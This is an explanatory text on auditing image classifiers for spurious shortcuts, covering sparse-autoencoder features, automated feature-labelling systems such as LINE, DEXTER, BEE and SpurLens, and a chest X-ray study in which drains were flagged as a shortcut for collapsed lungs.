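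### Splitting one unit into several features

A unit that responds to both sky and wires can mislead an audit, because its top-activating images may show only wires. A sparse autoencoder tries to separate such patterns. Its encoder E turns a layer's activity, a list of numbers a, into a much longer list z. Its decoder D then tries to reconstruct a from z. Karmacharya, Luschwitz and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretable Out-of-Distribution Detection*, describe the usual objective, which adds a penalty on activity to the reconstruction error:

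minimise over E and D: average of [ ‖a − D(z)‖² + λ × Σⱼ |zⱼ| ], where z = E(a)

Each entry of z is a feature. The penalty on absolute values works as it does in a sparse decision layer, except that it limits how many features are active in an image rather than how many nonzero weights a class has. A common variant drops the penalty and sets all but the k largest entries of z to zero.

Suppose that unit A has a value of 5 for wires and 3 for open sky, as in the earlier example, and that unit B has a value of 4 for sky and ignores wires. An autoencoder could learn one feature for each pattern:

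| Photograph | Unit A | Unit B | Wires feature | Sky feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| wires only | 5 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| sky only | 3 | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| wires and sky | 8 | 4 | 5 | 5 |

The new features reconstruct the units exactly if each point of "sky" adds 0.6 to unit A and 0.8 to unit B. They also have a lower penalty, since the sky photograph now activates one feature with a value of 5 instead of two units that add up to 7. If "airship" has a weight of 1.0 for unit A and 0 for unit B, the sky feature adds 5 × 0.6 × 1.0 = 3.0 to the airship score. This is the same amount as before, but an auditor who looks at the feature's top-activating images will now see sky.

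A sparse autoencoder can separate patterns that share a unit, but only if some photographs contain one pattern without the other. Its objective rewards sparsity, whether or not the resulting features are meaningful. If every photograph with wires also had open sky, one feature for the combination would have a lower penalty than two separate ones, so the autoencoder would tend to merge them. The same problem arises with drakes that are always photographed on ponds.

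It also gives the auditor many more features to choose from. One autoencoder for chest X-rays, described below, turns 768 numbers into 12,288 features, with at most 64 active at a time.

### Hands, knives and phones

In *BlueGlass*, Nandigramwar, Qutub and Scholl (2025) used a sparse autoencoder to audit Grounding DINO, a model that draws boxes around objects in photographs. For each feature, they collected the 64 boxes that activated it most across a set of everyday photographs, and a person looked for what those boxes had in common. This is easier with boxes than with whole photographs because boxes leave out most of the scene.

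Some features responded to animals, parts of objects or people playing on a field. Another responded to hands and was often active when the detector predicted "knife" or "cell phone", even though the picture sometimes showed no such object or only an unclear one.

This makes hands a good candidate for a shortcut, but Nandigramwar and colleagues suggest only that the model might rely on them in some cases. They present the feature as an example and don't count how often the model wrongly predicts a knife or phone. A gripping hand is also fair evidence of a held object. Testing the model on photographs of empty hands would show whether a hand alone triggers the prediction.

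### LINE: a search guided by activation

The obvious way to automate the annotator is to show a model the pictures that people used to see. Karmacharya and colleagues do this with GPT-5.5, which labels each feature from its top 25 images. LINE, the system that Zaigrajew and colleagues built, never looks at the top-activating images. It searches for a description whose pictures activate the feature:

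1. A program measures the feature's average activation on 50 photographs from each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The five highest-scoring class names and five random ones go on a scoreboard, with new scores based on generated pictures.
2. A language model, Llama 3.1 8B, reads the scoreboard and proposes a new description of one to three words.
3. An image generator makes five pictures of it, from varied angles and in varied lighting.
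4. The classifier processes the pictures, and the feature's average activation becomes the description's score.
5. After ten rounds of steps 2 to 4, the language model proposes a summary of the three best descriptions, which gets a score in the same way. The highest-scoring description on the board is the final label.

For one feature, the search began with "pool table" and "dumbbell" and arrived at "weightlifting". The summary, "table-based exercise", scored lower.

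Unlike most crowd audits, LINE tests each description on newly generated pictures before accepting it. But an image generator adds context that the prompt didn't mention. A picture of a "drake" will probably include a pond, so a water feature could score well under the label "drake". The starting list of labels may also favour objects over backgrounds, since ImageNet has no class for sky or grass. The search goes beyond that list, but on average only 25% of the final labels were new.

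*Language Models Can Explain Visual Features via Steering* (Ferrando, Lopez-Cuena and colleagues, 2026) avoids the unwanted context by using an empty image, so there is no duck to confuse with the water. The method increases the activation of one sparse-autoencoder feature in the part of a vision-language model that processes images, then prompts the language part to describe the image. The description could still reflect the language model's learned associations. The best descriptions came from a hybrid method that also used top-activating images. The technique also needs a model with a language part, which an ordinary classifier does not have.

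### LINE and DEXTER on the same 30 features

*DEXTER* (Carnemolla, Pennisi and colleagues, 2025), an older system, also searches for words whose pictures activate a feature or a class. A language model fills in the blank in a phrase such as "a picture of a ...", and an image generator draws the result. DEXTER then calculates how to adjust the language model's input so that the next picture activates the target more strongly. This requires access to the classifier's internal calculations, while LINE needs only the activations. To explain a whole class, DEXTER uses a vision-language model to caption the finished pictures and write a report. Optimising the words takes about ten minutes per class.

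Zaigrajew and colleagues compared the two systems on their six classes from Salient ImageNet. These are the labels for each class's five features, in the same order for both systems:

| Class | Crowd's label | DEXTER | LINE |
|---|---|---|---|
| jeep | core | tractor, truck, tractor, truck, ford | golfcart, European fire salamander, tractor, pickup, limousine |
| daisy | core | flower, daisy, daisy, daisy, daisy | sulphur-crested cockatoo, ground beetle, spiny, daisy, tick spider |
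| rifle | core | pistol, gun, rifle, gun, pistol | revolver, tripod, grand piano, gun accessory, revolver |
| patio | spurious | porch, chair, window, residence, room | sliding door, oxcart, iPod, golfcart, barber chair |
| bathing cap | spurious | child, shoulder, look, baby, population | head, swimsuit, macaque, shower cap, graduation attire |
| seat belt | spurious | leg, face, field, railway, park | scooter mower, eye coverings, car mirror, car mirror, car mirror |

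Both systems describe features but leave the reader to decide whether each one is core or spurious, so the comparison does not give a rate of agreement with the crowd. DEXTER's 15 labels for the core classes all name the object or something similar, so a reader would probably agree with the crowd that those features are core. A reader using LINE's labels would probably mark at least six of the same 15 features as spurious, including the salamander, the cockatoo and the grand piano. The label "shower cap" could lead to the opposite disagreement, because it sounds like a core feature of a bathing cap but the crowd marked that feature as spurious.

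The two systems gave the same label to only two of the 30 features. Zaigrajew and colleagues see strong alignment on the core classes, which is a fair description of most of the jeep and rifle features but not of the daisy features.

LINE's odd labels may still be correct. The crowd saw each feature only on photographs of one class, while LINE looks for whatever activates the feature most. A feature could respond to part of a daisy but even more strongly to a beetle. Someone auditing the daisy class needs to know what the feature responds to in photographs of daisies, which LINE does not look for. The researchers do acknowledge a failure with "graduation attire", which they attribute to a starting list unrelated to the feature and to a pattern that is hard to describe.

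Carnemolla and colleagues tested more classes, 15 with core features and 15 with spurious ones. They generated 100 pictures per class and counted how many activated that class. With only the class name as a prompt, the average was 86 for the core classes and 43 for the spurious ones. DEXTER's prompts raised these to 88 and 63. This fits the crowd's labels, since a picture of the object alone should activate a class less often when the classifier also relies on the surroundings. But the results varied widely between classes, and the generator may draw some objects, such as daisies, better than others, such as seat belts, which could also explain the gap.

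### A high score for a partial description

CoSy, the usual benchmark for machine descriptions, also uses generated pictures. It has two measures. The first, AUC, is the chance that a picture generated from the description activates the feature more than a random photograph does. The second is the difference between the average activations of the two groups, divided by the standard deviation for the random photographs. For 100 features of a ResNet-50, LINE averaged an AUC of 0.97, compared with 0.88 for the best older method.

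A description can get a high AUC without being right. Suppose a feature has a value of 10 for ducks, 2 for empty ponds and 0 for everything else, and one random photograph in 100 shows a duck or a pond. Pictures of empty ponds will then have higher feature values than about 99% of the random photographs, so the description "pond" gets an AUC of about 0.99, even though the feature responds five times as strongly to ducks.

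Zaigrajew and colleagues therefore also had a vision-language model rate how well each photograph in a large set fitted the description, and measured how well those ratings correlated with the feature's activations. For the same ResNet-50 features, the average correlation was only 0.08. Joining the three best descriptions with "and" raised it to 0.11. Some of the shortfall must come from the ratings, since a model's rating of how well "revolver" fits a photograph of a kitchen is mostly noise. Even so, an AUC of 0.97 does not mean that the description explains 97% of what the feature does.

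Another test used an image editor to remove the described object from photographs. Removing a volcano or a steam train lowered the corresponding feature's activation to almost zero. This result is closer to what an auditor wants to know, but the editor sometimes left the object in place or changed something else, so a person had to check the edited images.

### An audit of chest X-rays

In *Shaping & Monitoring Models through their Internal Representations*, Fel, Kowal and colleagues (2026) at the interpretability company Goodfire used machine labels to repair a classifier that detects collapsed lungs. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that shows up clearly on an X-ray, so a classifier can learn to detect the treatment instead of the disease. To make this shortcut as likely as possible, they trained the classifier on 576 patients with both a collapsed lung and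 a drain and 576 with neither.

They selected the 120 sparse-autoencoder features that best separated these two groups. For each feature, Claude Opus 5.5 received the five training radiographs that activated it most, with the active patches marked. Claude scored each feature from 0 for clear evidence of a collapsed lung to 10 for a clearly spurious cue, such as a device, an image border or a sign of how the picture was taken. Ordinary anatomy was meant to score near the middle.

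The model flagged 38 features with a score of 8 or more. Several of them responded to drains, which the prompt had not mentioned. Others responded to electrode leads, text printed on the image and the black strip at its edge. With a different prompt that mentioned drains, the model identified 24 features as responding to tubes or drains, and 18 of these were among the 38.

The researchers then used the flagged features to find the directions in which images with and without these cues differed, and trained the last layer with a penalty for relying on them. They tested the classifier on 100 patients, 25 for each combination of disease (present or absent) and drain (present or absent). Accuracy in the worst of these four groups was 33.3% after ordinary training and 56.0% after training on data in which drains were equally common with and without the disease. Several versions trained with the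 penalty reached at least 56.0%.

This result is impressive given that nobody told the annotator what to look for, but an accuracy of 56% is barely better than chance, and one patient in a group of 25 changes it by four points. The researchers also used drain labels, both to balance the 600 images from which they found the directions and to choose settings by worst-group accuracy on validation patients.

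They checked the flags against labelled drains rather than having a radiologist read the 38 features. The directions from the flagged features covered the labelled drain direction almost completely (0.983, where 1 is full coverage). This is good evidence that the model found the drain, but it doesn't show whether the model judged the other cues correctly. An automatic detector produced the drain labels.

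*Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) also supports treating wires as a suspected shortcut. It reports that "wiring" was one of the top concepts when a model classified radiographs from the same collection as normal or abnormal. The images that activated the concept most showed pacemaker wires and heart-monitor leads.

### Starting from words instead of pictures

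Other systems begin with a list of possible cues in words and then test them. For each cue s that GPT-4 proposes, *SpurLens* measures

gap = P("yes" | object, with s) − P("yes" | object, without s)

where "yes" means that the model under test reports the object. The cue with the largest gap is the result. This puts the test of reliance first, whereas a feature audit ends with a description that someone still has to test.

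The Maryland audit flagged nothing in 643 classes, whereas *SpurLens* returns a strongest cue for every class, though that cue can have almost no effect. *SpurLens* is designed for precision rather than completeness. Its filters remove anything its object detector might not detect reliably, such as "sunlight", and anything that is part of the object, such as a laptop's screen. It would therefore miss lighting and purse buckles, as a feature audit does.

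BEE, from Păduraru, Barbalau and colleagues, in *Bridging Explainability and Embeddings*, takes its list from the training images. A captioning model describes the images, a program extracts key phrases, and a language model helps remove those related to a class. The classifier uses CLIP, which represents texts and images as lists of numbers in the same space, so BEE can compare a phrase directly with the classifier's weights:

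score(phrase, class) = w(class) · t(phrase) − the lowest value of w(c) · t(phrase) over all classes c

Here t(phrase) is CLIP's list of numbers for the phrase, and w(class) is the list of weights for the class. A phrase that fits every class equally well scores zero. "Firemen" was one of the phrases that scored high for "fire truck". The classifier recognised the peafowl in all 1,000 generated pictures of one. When the prompt was "firemen and a peafowl", it recognised the peafowl in 5.3% of the pictures and labelled 93.4% as fire trucks. The effect is large, although the generator might sometimes have drawn part of a truck along with the firemen.

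BEE can find a cue that nobody suspected if a caption mentions it. Neither system is likely to find a cue that nobody would put into words, such as the inverted brightness of one hospital department's X-rays. An audit that starts from pictures gives someone a chance to notice such a cue.

### People and machines on the same task

Few studies directly compare human and machine annotators on the same features. *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026) describes one comparison in which 21 people did the same tasks as the study's automated system. They described a feature from five top-activating images, then predicted how strongly it would respond in each part of ten more images. The test took people 25 minutes on average, even though it covered only two features from a model of bird photographs, one for bare branches and one for water.

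Two features are too few to show which annotator is better, and both patterns have obvious names. The researchers also removed participants whose descriptions were missing or very vague, so the remaining group was probably more careful than a typical crowd.

Machines seem reliable at the narrower task of finding a cue that someone has already named. People who checked the object detector in *SpurLens* agreed with it about whether the cue was present 93% of the time on one collection and 90% on another.

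Carnemolla and colleagues compared how people and a language model rate whole explanations. They had DEXTER write reports on classifiers that guess people's ages, some trained on data with a gender bias. Human raters, who knew about the biases, gave the reports an average of 4.01 out of 5. The language model's average was 4.48, and its scores were higher on all four sets of reports. It may just use the scale differently, but an auditor should not assume that one model will catch another's mistakes.

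A more serious problem is that a machine annotator can have the same shortcuts as the classifier. On photographs that did not show the object, Qwen 3.5 reported it 1.9% of the time without the strongest cue and 18.8% of the time with it. LLaVA, another vision-language model, reported birds when shown a feeder. If such a model annotated the feeder feature, it might describe an empty feeder as a hummingbird, and the audit would record the feature as core. Both models are small, and the largest ones may make this mistake less often. The selection of five pictures can mislead a person too, but a person is unlikely to see a bird that isn't there.

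Switching to another model may not help much. Gemini and GPT-4 proposed largely the same cues. *SpurLens* interprets this as a sign that its results do not depend on the choice of model, but it could also mean that both models overlook the same cues.

People also set the standard that the annotator applies. The prompt for the chest X-rays explained what a collapsed lung looks like, including the visible edge of the lung and the area without lung markings beyond it. A model can apply such a rule to thousands of features, perhaps more consistently than five crowd workers who split three to two, but someone with medical knowledge has to decide what counts as evidence. LINE is also likely to struggle in specialised fields, because it needs an image generator that can draw the pattern correctly.

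An expert's time is probably best used to check a sample of the machine's answers, including features it did not flag. If a radiologist checked a random 30 of the 82 unflagged features in the chest X-ray audit and found three that responded to devices, the model would have missed about eight in total. Reviewing only the 38 flagged features would not reveal these misses.
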